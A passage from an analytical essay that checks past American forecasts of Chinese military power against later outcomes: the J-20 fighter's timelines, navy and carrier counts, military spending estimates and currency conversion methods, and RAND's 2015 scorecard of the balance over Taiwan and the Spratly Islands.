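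In January 2011, Dorsett said the United States had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would be ready. That is hard to reconcile with his remark the same month that it had been right in "an awful lot" of its assessments and had underestimated only "a handful" of things. Chang and Dotson similarly report no universal trend, but write elsewhere in their study that over the previous decade Chinese weapons consistently developed faster than Americans expected. Four weapons with a reputation for surprise can't show whether the United States generally underestimated how soon Chinese weapons would appear.

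### The J-20 stealth fighter

The fourth weapon, the J-20, is the best one to score, because forecasters had been putting dates on it since the 1990s. It is a fifth-generation fighter, the American term for stealthy aircraft such as the F-22 and F-35. (China calls it fourth-generation.)

In 1997 ONI forecast that the aircraft, which it called the XXJ, would enter service around 2015. FlightGlobal later reported that Washington had moved the date forward to 2010. Lo Chih-Cheng, a retired Taiwanese colonel, also expected it around 2010, and in 2005 Govinda Nair, an Indian brigadier writing for the US Army War College, expected it by 2015. The Pentagon seems to have disagreed, projecting in its 2003 report that China's fighter program would focus for the next twenty years on the F-10, now usually called the J-10, and on upgraded Russian Sukhois. The US government therefore held at least two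 incompatible views at once, and a critic or defender could later cite whichever suited their argument.

In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates defended his decision to stop buying F-22s at 187 aircraft by arguing that China was too far behind for the cut to matter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo*, he said in April that he had seen intelligence that Russia would reach initial operational capability with a fifth-generation fighter in 2016 and that China would do so four years later, which implies 2020. On June 1 he told airmen in Alaska that in 2020 the United States would have roughly 1,200 fifth-generation fighters and "the Chinese will have zero," with China's total rising to "a few hundred" by 2025, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. In a July speech in Chicago, about six weeks later, he again said China would have none by 2020,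 but he lowered his 2025 figure for China to "a handful." Inside Defense gives his American figure in that speech as nearly 1,100.

That November General He Weirong, deputy commander of the Chinese air force, said on state television that China would field a fifth-generation fighter within eight to ten years, or between 2017 and 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that this was earlier than Gates had forecast. By May 2010 American intelligence had moved close to He's estimate. Wayne Ulman of the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which studies foreign aircraft and missiles, testified that China would deploy the fighter around 2018.

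The J-20 made its first public flight on January 11, 2011, while Gates was in Beijing. Outside observers had expected a first flight in 2012, so the date error for that stage is −1 year, or nearly −2 if the anonymous Chinese sources who told Jane's that it had already been flying for almost a year were right. Gates had forecast when China would have the fighter in operation, so the flight did not prove him wrong, although many people thought it did. *China Didn't Get the Memo* describes the aircraft's appearance as seemingly beating his predictions. Comparing a 2011 first flight with a 2020 date for initial operational capability makes the error look like nine years, but it was too early to know the actual error.

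According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Gates had already conceded on his way to Beijing that China "may be somewhat further ahead" than American intelligence had predicted, but he stood by his claim that there would be a "vast disparity" in the number of deployed fifth-generation aircraft by the mid-2020s.

The J-20's entry into service has more than one possible date. Air Recognition's *China's homegrown J-20 fighter jet enters service with PLAAF* cites a brief announcement on state television on March 10, 2017. The Defense Ministry declared the aircraft officially in service on September 28 of that year, although flight tests were continuing, according to China Daily's *China's J-20 fighter jet put into service* (2017). Factories were still building it at a low rate, according to Defense News' *China’s J-20 stealth fighter jet is in service*. In *Does China’s J-20 Rival Other Stealth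 Fighters?*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, was unsure whether the J-20 had reached initial operational capability. The aircraft had reportedly gone to a testing facility, and CSIS thought it unlikely to be fully operational before 2018 or 2019. The air force later announced that it had sent J-20s to frontline squadrons, according to Lin and Singer's *China's J-20 stealth fighter jet has officially entered service*.

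The table uses September 2017, the official date, for every forecast of service or IOC.

| Forecaster and year | Stage | Forecast date | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONI, 1997 | Service | around 2015 | +2 |
| US revision, after 1997 | Service | 2010 | +7 |
| Lo, 2004 | Service | around 2010 | +7 |
| Nair, 2005 | Service | by 2015 | +2 |
| Gates, April 2009 | IOC | 2020 | −3 |
| He, November 2009 | Service | 2017 to 2019 | 0 |
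| Ulman, May 2010 | Service | around 2018 | −1 |
| Outside observers, before 2011 | First flight | 2012 | −1 |

Four of the seven forecasts of when the J-20 would enter service or reach IOC were too early, two were too late, and He's forecast was right. If the aircraft became operational in 2018, Ulman was right too and Gates's error shrinks to −2. People think of the J-20 as an American underestimate because they remember Gates's forecast and have mostly forgotten the others. ONI's original estimate, made twenty years before the aircraft entered service, was closer than the one Gates cited in 2009.

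Older forecasts mostly predicted that new weapons would appear earlier than they did, while newer ones were about right or too late. Warhead projections erred similarly, with older ones too high and recent ones too low. The Pentagon's 2003 projection is an exception, because it assumed that China would still be concentrating on older designs in 2023.

He Weirong's successful forecast also complicates Chang and Dotson's warning against taking Chinese official statements at face value. That warning would have been sound before the 2007 satellite test. But He was a senior officer in the service that was going to receive the J-20, and he gave a better date than the American defense secretary. A procurement date from someone who knows the program is probably more reliable than a diplomat's statement of policy.

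Gates's forecast that China would have no fifth-generation fighters in 2020 was wrong whichever date of entry into service a scorer uses, and his later remark about numbers does not change that. The claim that America would have many more of them is a separate forecast and should be scored separately. So should his forecast of "a handful" for 2025, though that already looks much too low. Newdick wrote in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (December 2026) that the J-20 fleet was still growing at an impressive pace.

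### Weapons that came late

The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* reports that China has delayed production of its next nuclear missile submarine, the Type 096, and that its new bomber, the H-20, also appears to be behind schedule. It doesn't give the original dates, so someone scoring the forecasts can count both weapons as late but can't tell by how much.

The DF-31A missile appeared two years later than the CIA had forecast. China's own schedules slip as well. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), China had planned to have the first Xiapu reactor running in 2023, but it is probably still in testing. Outside analysts who adopted the official plan as their forecast would have been at least a year or two too early.

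The most interesting late arrival may be a long-range successor to the DF-21D. Stokes's 2009 study did not stop at the rudimentary missile due in 2010. It laid out three further steps, each tied to the end of one of China's five-year plans:

- by 2015, a range of 3,000 kilometers and better maneuvering
- by 2020, precision strikes with conventional warheads at 8,000 kilometers
- by 2025, precision strikes anywhere in the world

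The DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, best matches the 2020 step. Erickson (2025), in *U.S. Department of Defense/War Annual Reports to Congress on China's Military Power*, notes that the Pentagon's 2025 report is the first to describe it as fielded and to show it with a conventional warhead. An anti-ship version is also operational. A year earlier, the Pentagon had written only that the DF-27 might have such options.

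If China first fielded the DF-27 in 2024, the year the 2025 report mostly covers, the date error for the 2020 step is +4 years. China may have fielded it earlier without the Pentagon saying so publicly, which would make the error smaller. The DF-27 can reach only part of the United States, so it does not meet the 2025 goal of global range. Still, Stokes expected China to extend a missile designed to hit ships near its coast into one that could strike across an ocean, and fifteen years later it had largely done so.

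### The fighters of December 2024

In December 2024 two Chinese companies each flew a different tailless combat aircraft for the first time. FlightGlobal gives their provisional names as the Chengdu J-36 and the Shenyang J-50, also known as the J-XDS. The Pentagon calls them sixth-generation prototypes, describes their development as "nascent," and expects such aircraft to be operational by 2035.

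The J-20 gives a rough check on that date. It entered official service six years and eight months after its first public flight. At the same pace, an aircraft that first flew in December 2024 would enter service around August 2031. The Pentagon's forecast of "by 2035" would still be correct, but an American planner who had prepared for 2035 would be about four years behind.

The new aircraft could also take longer. The J-20 may have flown in secret for most of a year before its public debut, in which case its development was slower than it looked. The Pentagon reports that in January 2025 Chinese authorities placed the J-20's lead designer and his company's general manager under investigation, as part of a wider purge of the arms industry. The new aircraft are also more ambitious, and one earlier program is weak evidence of how long they will take.

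After two years of test flights, outsiders still don't know how good the aircraft are. In *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up*, Altman (2026) asked Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary until January 2025, how they compared with American designs. Kendall thought American technology was generally more sophisticated, but said of the Chinese aircraft, "They may not be quite as good as us, but I don't know."

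## Estimates of fleet size and military spending

Ships are easier to forecast than warheads or fighters. A large warship takes years to build, in a yard that satellites can photograph, and then serves for decades. Most of the ships China will have in five years are therefore already at sea or under construction. Military spending is much harder to forecast. China publishes a military budget each year, but analysts disagree about what it leaves out and how to convert yuan into dollars, and they still disagree about what China spent twenty years ago.

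### The size of the fleet

The Pentagon counts China's *battle force*, which includes submarines, aircraft carriers, cruisers, destroyers, frigates, corvettes, amphibious ships and the larger support vessels. It excludes the coast guard and several dozen small missile boats.

The Pentagon's projection of the size of China's navy in 2025 shrank with each edition of its China report from 2021 to 2023. The 2021 edition gave 420 ships for 2025 and 460 for 2030, and the 2022 edition gave 400 and 440. Erickson (2024), in *U.S. Department of Defense Annual Reports to Congress on China’s Military Power*, records 395 and 435 from the 2023 edition. Most of the first cut may have been due to reclassification, because China was moving about 20 corvettes from its navy to its coast guard at the time.

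The Pentagon has not published a 2025 count to check these projections against. Its December 2025 report offers little data on fleet size, as Erickson notes. The 2023 edition gives a count of over 370 ships at the end of 2022. If the fleet has not shrunk since, the ratio errors are at most 1.14 for the 2021 projection and 1.07 for the 2023 one.

Those ratios mostly reflect ships that already existed, which helps explain why they look so much better than the ones for the warhead projections. The 2023 edition projected only 25 more ships over three years, from a base of 370. The Pentagon also seems to have assumed constant growth, since its figures imply about eight more ships a year both before and after 2025. The same edition put the submarine force at 60 boats and projected 65 by 2025, and no later official count of submarines is public either.

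The number of ships is also a poor measure of a fleet's power. China built 72 Jiangdao-class corvettes of roughly 1,400 tons each. Together they displace about as much as one American aircraft carrier, but they would count as 72 ships.

Counting missile cells, the vertical tubes from which modern warships fire their larger missiles, gives a third ranking. The Jiangdao has none. China's Renhai cruiser has 112 and its Luyang III destroyer has 64, so the 8 cruisers and 25 destroyers in the 2023 report carried about 2,500 in total. The US Navy has more than 70 destroyers of a single class with at least 90 cells each, or over 6,300 in total. An analyst can therefore use accurate figures to make either navy look ahead, citing hulls for China or tonnage or cells for the United States. None of these measures accounts for how many American ships could reach a war near China in time.

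### Aircraft carriers

China has few enough aircraft carriers that forecasts can be checked ship by ship. The Pentagon's 2023 report expected China to commission its third, the Fujian, in 2024. China commissioned it on November 5, 2025, according to a photo caption in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). The forecast was one calendar year too early, even though the ship was already afloat when the Pentagon made it.

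The latest figure is much more ambitious. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury 2025) reports a Pentagon estimate that China will add six carriers by 2035 and have nine, compared with America's 11. Erickson describes the same passage as a Chinese goal. Projections and goals should be scored separately, because China could miss its goal without the Pentagon having misjudged anything.

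China commissioned its first carrier in 2012, its second in 2019 and its third in 2025, or about one every six and a half years. To have nine by the end of 2035, it would need to commission six more, or one every 20 months. Chinese yards could build several at once, and the country has surprised forecasters with its building rate before. But the Pentagon has never had to forecast Chinese carrier production at close to this pace, so its small error on the Fujian is weak evidence that its forecast of nine will be accurate.

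### Two old projections of spending

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2002) estimated that China's military spending could rise "over threefold to fourfold" in real terms by 2020, assuming that spending would follow economic growth.

Checking the Pentagon's range requires a series that is adjusted for inflation and uses one method throughout. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in which spending rises from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, in constant prices. That is a factor of 3.9, or 7.4 percent a year, though CSIS calls it nearly fivefold. Eighteen years of 7.4 percent growth would multiply spending by 3.6, which is within the Pentagon's range.

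China's official budgets give a similar result. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calculates that the official budget grew by an average of 12.7 percent a year from 2001 to 2014 and 7 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. At those rates, the 2020 budget would be 6.3 times the 2002 one. Chinese prices rose by roughly 2.5 to 4.1 percent a year, so the real increase was about three- to fourfold.

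The forecast of growth in military spending held up because its assumption about spending as a share of the economy was right. CSIS finds that military spending has stayed at or below 2 percent of China's economy for more than two decades. Budget forecasters therefore only needed to get economic growth about right, while those forecasting the warhead stockpile had to guess when China's leaders would change their minds.

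The Pentagon did much worse at estimating the starting level of China's military spending. It put total spending in 2002 at about $65 billion, against an announced budget of $20 billion, and elsewhere in the same report suggested that the true total might be four times the announced one. A year later it widened the estimate to between $45 billion and $65 billion. In 2008 it said China had spent as much as $139 billion the year before, more than three times the official figure, according to *China Military Expansion Could Have Global Implications* (2008), from DVIDS, the US military's news service. By 2025 the Pentagon thought the true figure was only 32 to 63 percent above the official one.

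China may have moved some hidden spending into its published budget over those years. But the early Pentagon estimates were probably also too high, since RAND, working for the US Air Force, put China's 2003 spending at only 1.4 to 1.7 times the official number. The Pentagon's figures also fit its growth forecast poorly. It estimated spending at $65 billion for 2002, or about $113 billion in 2024 dollars, and at $304 billion to $377 billion for 2024. By these estimates, spending was 2.7 to 3.3 times its 2002 level four years after the forecast's target date. The 2024 estimate is also unsettled, because a year earlier the Pentagon had put it at $330 billion to $450 billion.

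In *China's Defense Spending Is Lower Than Previous Outside Estimates* (2005), RAND projected that China's military spending could reach $185 billion in 2025, in 2001 dollars. This was the middle projection, which assumed that China would spend 2.3 percent of its output on the military. The maximum projection assumed 5 percent and came to $403 billion. RAND valued soldiers' pay at Chinese purchasing power and weapons at the market exchange rate, so its totals are higher than a plain currency conversion would give.

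American consumer prices rose by about 80 percent between 2001 and 2025, which turns RAND's projection of $185 billion into about $335 billion. SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is $335.5 billion, so the ratio error is 1.0. The match is partly luck, because a broader American price index rose by about 60 percent, and using it would lower the projection to about $300 billion and the ratio to 0.9. SIPRI also converts all spending at the market exchange rate, while RAND adjusted for purchasing power. The projection was too low compared with an estimate that makes that adjustment.

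RAND also made two errors that offset each other. It underestimated China's economic growth, which it projected at an average of 5 percent a year, and overestimated the military's share of the economy. It also got the mix of spending wrong. RAND expected weapons and research to take 28 percent of the military budget in 2025, but China told the United Nations that equipment took 42.4 percent of its military spending in 2024.

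| Forecaster and year | Subject and target date | Projected | Later figure | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2021 | Battle force, 2025 | 420 | over 370 at the end of 2022 | at most 1.14 |
| Pentagon, 2022 | Battle force, 2025 | 400 | over 370 at the end of 2022 | at most 1.08 |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Battle force, 2025 | 395 | over 370 at the end of 2022 | at most 1.07 |
| Pentagon, 2002 | Real growth in spending, 2002 to 2020 | 3 to 4 times | about 3.6 times | 0.8 to 1.1 |
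| RAND, 2005 (middle) | Spending, 2025 | $185 billion (2001 dollars) | $335.5 billion (SIPRI, 2025 dollars) | 1.0 |
| RAND, 2005 (maximum) | Spending, 2025 | $403 billion (2001 dollars) | $335.5 billion (SIPRI, 2025 dollars) | 2.2 |

### How one budget becomes several totals

China's official budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at the market exchange rate. American politicians and analysts have given totals up to three times as large for about the same date. In 2023, Senator Dan Sullivan put Chinese spending at "probably close to about $700 billion." *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) examines the sources of such figures and estimates the total at $471 billion.

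They first added items that the official budget omits, such as the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. They then converted each kind of spending into dollars at its own rate.

| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars, market rate | Billion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
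| Coast guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Military construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Pensions and family support | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

Analysts dispute the omitted items, but their disagreements change the total only slightly. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* puts the People's Armed Police at $45 billion in 2022, far above the $25.5 billion that Fravel and colleagues use for 2024. The lower figure is close to the official central budget for the force. CSIS says many people consider that budget a serious undercount. Using the higher figure would add about $20 billion, or 4 percent, to the total.

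The conversion into dollars matters much more. A yuan buys more in China than its market value suggests, because wages and many local goods are cheap there. *Purchasing power parity* (PPP) rates correct for this by comparing what the same goods cost in each country. In the World Bank's survey for 2017, the market rate was 6.8 yuan to the dollar and the PPP rate for the whole economy was 4.2. The PPP rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3, so at the market rate these goods cost more in China than in the United States, partly because China imported much of its advanced machinery.

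The high estimates of China's military spending gain most from how they convert wages into dollars. Fravel and colleagues compared the pay of sergeants, $2,730 a month in the US Army and about 7,300 yuan in the PLA, which gives a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, had calculated a rate of 1.2 from wage shares and other indirect data. Military pay of 100 billion yuan is worth $14 billion at the market rate of about 7.2, $37 billion at the sergeants' rate and $83 billion at Robertson's.

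The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, also adjusted the PLA's labor costs, using the average wage of Chinese government workers. It put Chinese spending at 87 percent of the American total and concluded that China's military resources "closely rival" America's. Fravel and colleagues object that the study removed research from the American budget but added it to the Chinese one. They also object to converting weapons spending at the economy-wide rate, as some high estimates do, because that rate reflects the prices of consumer goods and services as well as military equipment.

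The $700 billion figure requires converting China's full 2.396 trillion yuan at an average of 3.4 yuan to the dollar, a more generous rate than the one for the economy as a whole. To justify that rate, nearly everything in the budget would have to be as cheap in China as labor-intensive goods are.

Defenders of the high estimates can argue that China gets more soldiers for its money. Fravel and colleagues reply that purchasing power parity comparisons are valid only for equivalent goods, and that a two-year conscript is not equivalent to an American professional with years of training. This is a good argument against pricing conscripts at American wages, but it depends on a judgment about quality that price surveys cannot provide.

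Their own equipment rate of 9.3 is also questionable. It is based on the World Bank's figure for civilian machinery, but Chinese warships are built in domestic yards that get most of their steel and labor at home. The rate may therefore undervalue Chinese ships, even if it suits jet engines and advanced chips.

The comparison with America also depends on what is counted. Fravel and colleagues add veterans' benefits and homeland security to the Pentagon's budget and get an American total of $1.23 trillion to $1.32 trillion, which puts China at 36 to 38 percent of the American level. Veterans' benefits, which do not pay for ships, account for $369 billion of that total. Removing pensions and veterans' payments from both sides, and keeping only the coast guard from homeland security, puts China at about 46 percent. The gap is still large, but smaller than under the broader count.

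Fravel and colleagues point out that China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and carriers, and less naval tonnage, than a country spending $700 billion a year should have. This is weaker evidence of lower spending than it seems, because a fleet is the product of decades of spending, as RAND noted in 2005. A country that had only recently matched another's annual spending would still have the smaller fleet.

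### The equipment study of December 2026

A study by the Long Term Strategy Group, a defense consultancy in Washington, estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on buying equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (December 4, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) reported that China's lead began in 2022, at roughly $3 billion. The study does not dispute that America spends far more overall. It attributes China's lead in equipment spending to the large share of the Pentagon's money that goes to operations, maintenance and civilian staff.

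The consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, says her team estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems, rather than converting Chinese spending into dollars. China's official 2024 budget allocated 42.4 percent, or about 708 billion yuan, to equipment. That is $98 billion at the market rate and $76 billion at the equipment rate that Fravel and colleagues use. It would equal $158 billion only at a rate of about 4.5 yuan to the dollar. China may also buy some weapons outside the official budget, which would explain part of the difference.

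Pricing a rival's purchases at one's own prices tends to make the rival look bigger. China buys many ships partly because they are cheap to build there, and the consultancy's method values them at what expensive American yards would charge. Pricing American purchases at Chinese costs would probably raise the American total too, since the United States buys many things that are difficult for China to make. The consultancy's method estimates what it would cost America to match China's purchases. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but it differs from how much China spends, and headlines that say "outspent" blur the two.

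The consultancy has an interest in the subject. It has done contract research for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and its study came out while Congress was debating President Trump's request for $1.5 trillion in military spending. The number may still be right, but this is a reason to want the item-by-item prices, which the news reports do not give. The $6 billion lead is 4 percent of the Pentagon's $152 billion, so it would disappear if the consultancy priced Chinese weapons 4 percent too high on average.

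Press accounts contrasted the study with the views of Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained American foreign policy. Swaine called threat inflation "a major problem" in judging China's military, but he wrote that as a general warning in June 2022, before the study came out. The 2024 article by Fravel and colleagues is more directly relevant, and it conflicts with the study less than their headlines suggest. Replacing the article's equipment figure with the consultancy's $158 billion would raise its total for China from $471 billion to about $550 billion, still less than half of its American total.

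Trump's figure is much further from any of these. When he urged Congress to approve the money, he wrote that China was spending over $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. That is about 12 times SIPRI's estimate. SIPRI's figure is 5.1 percent of Chinese government spending, so $4 trillion would be about 60 percent of that spending.

The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* quotes the consultancy's forecast that "on current trends" the American military will face a better-armed opponent, in both quantity and quality, for the first time in decades or even centuries. The quoted passage gives no date and no measure of "better armed," so nobody can score the forecast.

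## RAND's scorecards of the balance over Taiwan and the Spratly Islands

A *scorecard* uses force counts and models of combat to rate which side has the advantage in one kind of operation. It tries to account for what each side could do with its forces, which counts of ships, missiles and dollars don't show. For example, a fighter based 200 kilometers from a battle is more useful than one based 2,000 kilometers away, and neither can take off from a runway full of craters. *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues, 2015), the broadest public attempt, rated American and Chinese forces over two decades. The US Air Force paid RAND for the study, which used only published information.

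### Ten operations, two wars, four years

The study has ten scorecards. Four concern the air: Chinese missile attacks on American air bases, the fight for control of the air, American flights into defended Chinese airspace, and American attacks on Chinese air bases. Two concern each side's ability to sink the other's ships. Two cover attacks on satellites, one covers cyberwarfare, and the last covers the ability of each side's nuclear forces to survive a first strike.

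Heginbotham and colleagues assessed each operation in two hypothetical wars. In one, China invades Taiwan, about 160 kilometers from the mainland. In the other, China seizes an island in the Spratlys, a chain in the South China Sea that several countries claim, and American forces try to drive it out. The Spratlys lie at least 900 kilometers from China's Hainan Island, so comparing the two wars shows how much distance matters.

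RAND's researchers rated each operation for 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. RAND published the study in September 2015, so only the 2017 ratings are projections, and they look just two years ahead. The researchers used the same method for every year and changed only the forces, so a change in a rating reflects a change in forces.

Nine of the scorecards use five ratings: major US advantage, US advantage, approximate parity, Chinese advantage and major Chinese advantage. A side has the advantage if it can achieve its main objectives in roughly the first three weeks of the war while the other side would have trouble doing so. The nuclear scorecard instead rates how confident each country can be that its weapons would survive. China's confidence rises from low to medium in 2017, while America's is high throughout.

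### From missile counts to a rating at Kadena

The closest major American air base to Taiwan is Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa. China has 39 air bases within 800 kilometers of Taipei, so losing Kadena would hurt the United States far more than losing any one base would hurt China.

The model starts with the number of conventionally armed ballistic missiles that could reach Okinawa. China had none in 1996 or 2003. For 2010, RAND estimated 36 to 72, all of them DF-21Cs, a land-attack missile related to the anti-ship DF-21D. For 2017, it projected 108 to 274, including the newer DF-16. The range is wide because nobody outside China knew how many missiles China had for each launcher or how many it was producing.

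Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its *circular error probable*, the radius of the circle within which half the missiles land. For the DF-21C, it is about 50 meters. RAND assumed that each missile would scatter 82 small bombs over a circle 600 feet wide. Each bomb would dig a crater five feet across, and the craters together would leave no clear strip wide enough for a fighter.

A fighter needs a strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide. Kadena has two runways, each 12,000 feet long, so China would have to cut each one in two places to stop fighters from using them. Tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, need 7,000 feet, so one cut in each runway would stop them.

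Some missiles fail or get shot down. In one example, a missile that is 85 percent reliable and accurate to 40 meters has an 84 percent chance of cutting a 200-foot-wide runway, and two have a 98 percent chance. Firing two missiles at each of the four points would have a 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, chance of closing the base to fighters.

American crews would then fill the craters, and China would fire again. The baseline case assumes that repairing a cut takes eight hours, that 75 percent of missiles arrive, and that China knows exactly which cuts to hit again and fires every available missile at Kadena's runways. The published results fit a simple formula in which the number of days fighters stay grounded equals the number of missiles minus 12, divided by six.

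Heginbotham and colleagues then changed the assumptions one step at a time. Each column below keeps the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Missiles fired at Kadena | Baseline | Four-hour repairs, half of missiles arrive | China can't see the damage | One more runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (2010, low) | 4 days | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 72 (2010, high) | 10 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 108 (2017, low) | 16 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
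| 274 (2017, high) | 43 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The number of missiles changes the 2017 result by a factor of less than three, while the other assumptions change it by a factor of more than 25, so later missile counts can check only a small part of the uncertainty. The short version, RAND's *Chinese Attacks on Air Bases in Asia*, gives the baseline figures of 16 to 43 days but none of the lower ones, although it warns that 43 days would require China to neglect other targets.

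Even a short runway closure could be serious, because China could also attack aircraft and fuel on the ground, and repairing the runway would not replace lost aircraft. Without missile defenses, 108 missiles could cover Kadena's parking areas four times. A salvo of 60 cruise missiles would have a better than 90 percent chance of hitting any given hangar, shelter or large fuel tank.

The last step turns days of closure into a rating. Heginbotham and colleagues rated the Taiwan case a major US advantage in 1996 and 2003, parity in 2010 and a Chinese advantage in 2017. They stopped short of a major Chinese advantage in 2017 because the American base on Guam would probably stay open for at least part of the war. No formula produced these ratings, although Defense News called the study objective. The researchers ask whether five or ten days of closure should count as an advantage, and call the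 choice partly subjective. Someone who expected fast repairs and good missile defenses could reasonably have rated 2017 as parity.

### The ratings for 2017

The Diplomat's *China-US War Over Taiwan and Spratlys* lists the areas in which China had caught up or moved ahead.

| Operation | Taiwan, 2017 | Spratlys, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese attacks on US air bases | Chinese advantage | Parity |
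| Control of the air | Parity | US advantage |
| US flights into Chinese airspace | Parity | US advantage |
| US attacks on Chinese air bases | US advantage | US advantage |
| Chinese attacks on US ships | Chinese advantage | Parity |
| US attacks on Chinese ships | US advantage | US advantage |
| US attacks on satellites | Parity | Parity |
| Chinese attacks on satellites | Parity | Parity |
| Cyberwarfare | US advantage | US advantage |

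Over Taiwan, the number of areas with an American advantage fell from seven in 1996 to four in 2010 and three in 2017. Over the Spratlys, it fell from eight to seven to five. China did not have a major advantage in any area in any of those years.

Adding up the ratings does not show who would win, because an invader has to succeed at nearly everything, while the United States might save Taiwan just by sinking the ships that carry the troops. In the model for 2017, American submarines alone destroy almost 40 percent of China's landing fleet in a week, with about two submarines lost. In the 1996 version, they destroy the whole fleet. Most of the decline comes from China having more ships, so the rating that matters most to an invasion still favored the United States.

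The parity rating for control of the air is more fragile. To win the air battle over Taiwan within a week, the United States would have needed less than one wing of 72 fighters in the region in 1996 and four to seven wings in 2017. Heginbotham and colleagues estimated that American bases and carriers within range could hold 4.5 to seven wings, depending on how tightly the Air Force packed them in. The United States would need seven wings if most fighters had to fly from Guam, as they would if missiles closed Kadena. But the researchers did not feed the missile results into the air model, so the parity rating may be too favorable to the United States.

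### The 2017 inputs against later counts

The Pentagon's 2018 China report, which mostly describes 2017, allows a rough check of RAND's missile projections. RAND expected about 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon counted 1,000 to 1,200. RAND expected 108 to 274 medium-range missiles, and the Pentagon counted 200 to 300. The categories differ somewhat, because RAND left out nuclear missiles and included the DF-16, but the true number of medium-range missiles was probably in the upper part of RAND's range.

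The cruise missile projection looks too high. RAND expected 450 to 1,250, while the Pentagon counted only 200 to 300 launched from the ground. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because RAND's also included missiles launched from aircraft and ships. But RAND had assumed that China would keep making 50 to 150 a year after 2012, and the ground-launched force doesn't seem to have grown at all. This is the same kind of mistake as extending a warhead trend in a straight line, except that here it produced an overestimate.

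RAND listed a conventional missile able to reach Guam as only "possible" by 2017. China showed one, the DF-26, at a parade the same month RAND published the study, and confirmed in April 2018 that it was in service. The other sources RAND cited had correctly expected such a missile between 2016 and 2019.

RAND counted 66 percent of China's attack submarines as modern in 2015 and expected more than two-thirds to be modern in 2017. Assuming no change would have been about as accurate as this projection.

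Heginbotham and colleagues projected that China would have no stealth fighters in 2017 and wrote that it was "likely years from fielding an actual capability." The J-20 officially entered service in September 2017. There were too few J-20s to affect the 2017 balance much, but the study's comparison of American stealth fighters with a Chinese force that had none was soon out of date.

### Did American dominance recede?

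Heginbotham and colleagues' most important forecast was that American dominance in Asia would recede between 2020 and 2030 if both militaries stayed on roughly their current paths. They suggested that a "tipping point", at which China could win temporary control of the air and sea in the opening battles, might come as early as 2020 over Taiwan and a decade or more later in more distant places. They did not mean that China would win the war. RAND's press release for the study, *China's Military Modernization Increasingly Challenges U.S. Defense Capabilities in Asia* (2015), adds that the United States would probably still win a long one.

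Chinese forces have since moved in the direction the researchers expected. The 2024 edition of the Pentagon report counted about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles, more than four times as many as in 2018. Under the assumptions most favorable to the United States, 274 missiles would close Kadena for 1.5 days in the 2015 model. At that rate, firing all 1,300 would close the base for about a week. China would never use its whole stock that way, and some of those missiles are needed for other purposes, but good defenses and quick repairs now help much less than they did in the 2015 model.

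The nuclear ratio has changed too. Heginbotham and colleagues expected the United States to have at least 13 times as many warheads as China in 2017. The United States now has about six times as many, according to the Federation of American Scientists' current estimates, although the two comparisons may count warheads differently.

Later judgments of the overall balance agree with the forecast. In 2023 David Ochmanek and other RAND researchers argued in *Inflection Point* that American defense strategy had become insolvent, meaning that the planned forces could no longer carry it out. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy, which Congress set up, concluded in July 2024 that China had largely negated the American military advantage in the western Pacific.

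That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND staff supported the commission's work, and all these analysts study much the same public facts about Chinese missiles and American bases. They are also checking their judgments against each other, not against an outcome. China's missile force has grown, which makes the forecast of receding American dominance more likely to be right, but nobody can say whether China passed a tipping point in 2020 or has yet to reach one. The forecast for the Spratlys cannot be checked until 2030 or later.

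American countermeasures also complicate the check, because they may have slowed the erosion. The 2015 study urged the United States to spread its aircraft over more bases and seek more access in the Philippines, and in 2023 the Philippines opened four more sites to American forces.

### RAND's studies of 2000 and 2009

RAND had already studied a war over Taiwan twice. In *Dire Strait?* (2000), David Shlapak, David Orletsky and Barry Wilson judged that a Chinese invasion in the next few years would be very bloody and quite likely to fail, especially if the United States gave Taiwan even modest help in the air. In *A Question of Balance* (2009), the same three and two colleagues were much gloomier about the air battle. They thought Chinese missiles could shut down Taiwan's air bases and that the United States and Taiwan could no longer be confident of controlling the sky, but they still considered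 an invasion a great gamble for Beijing.

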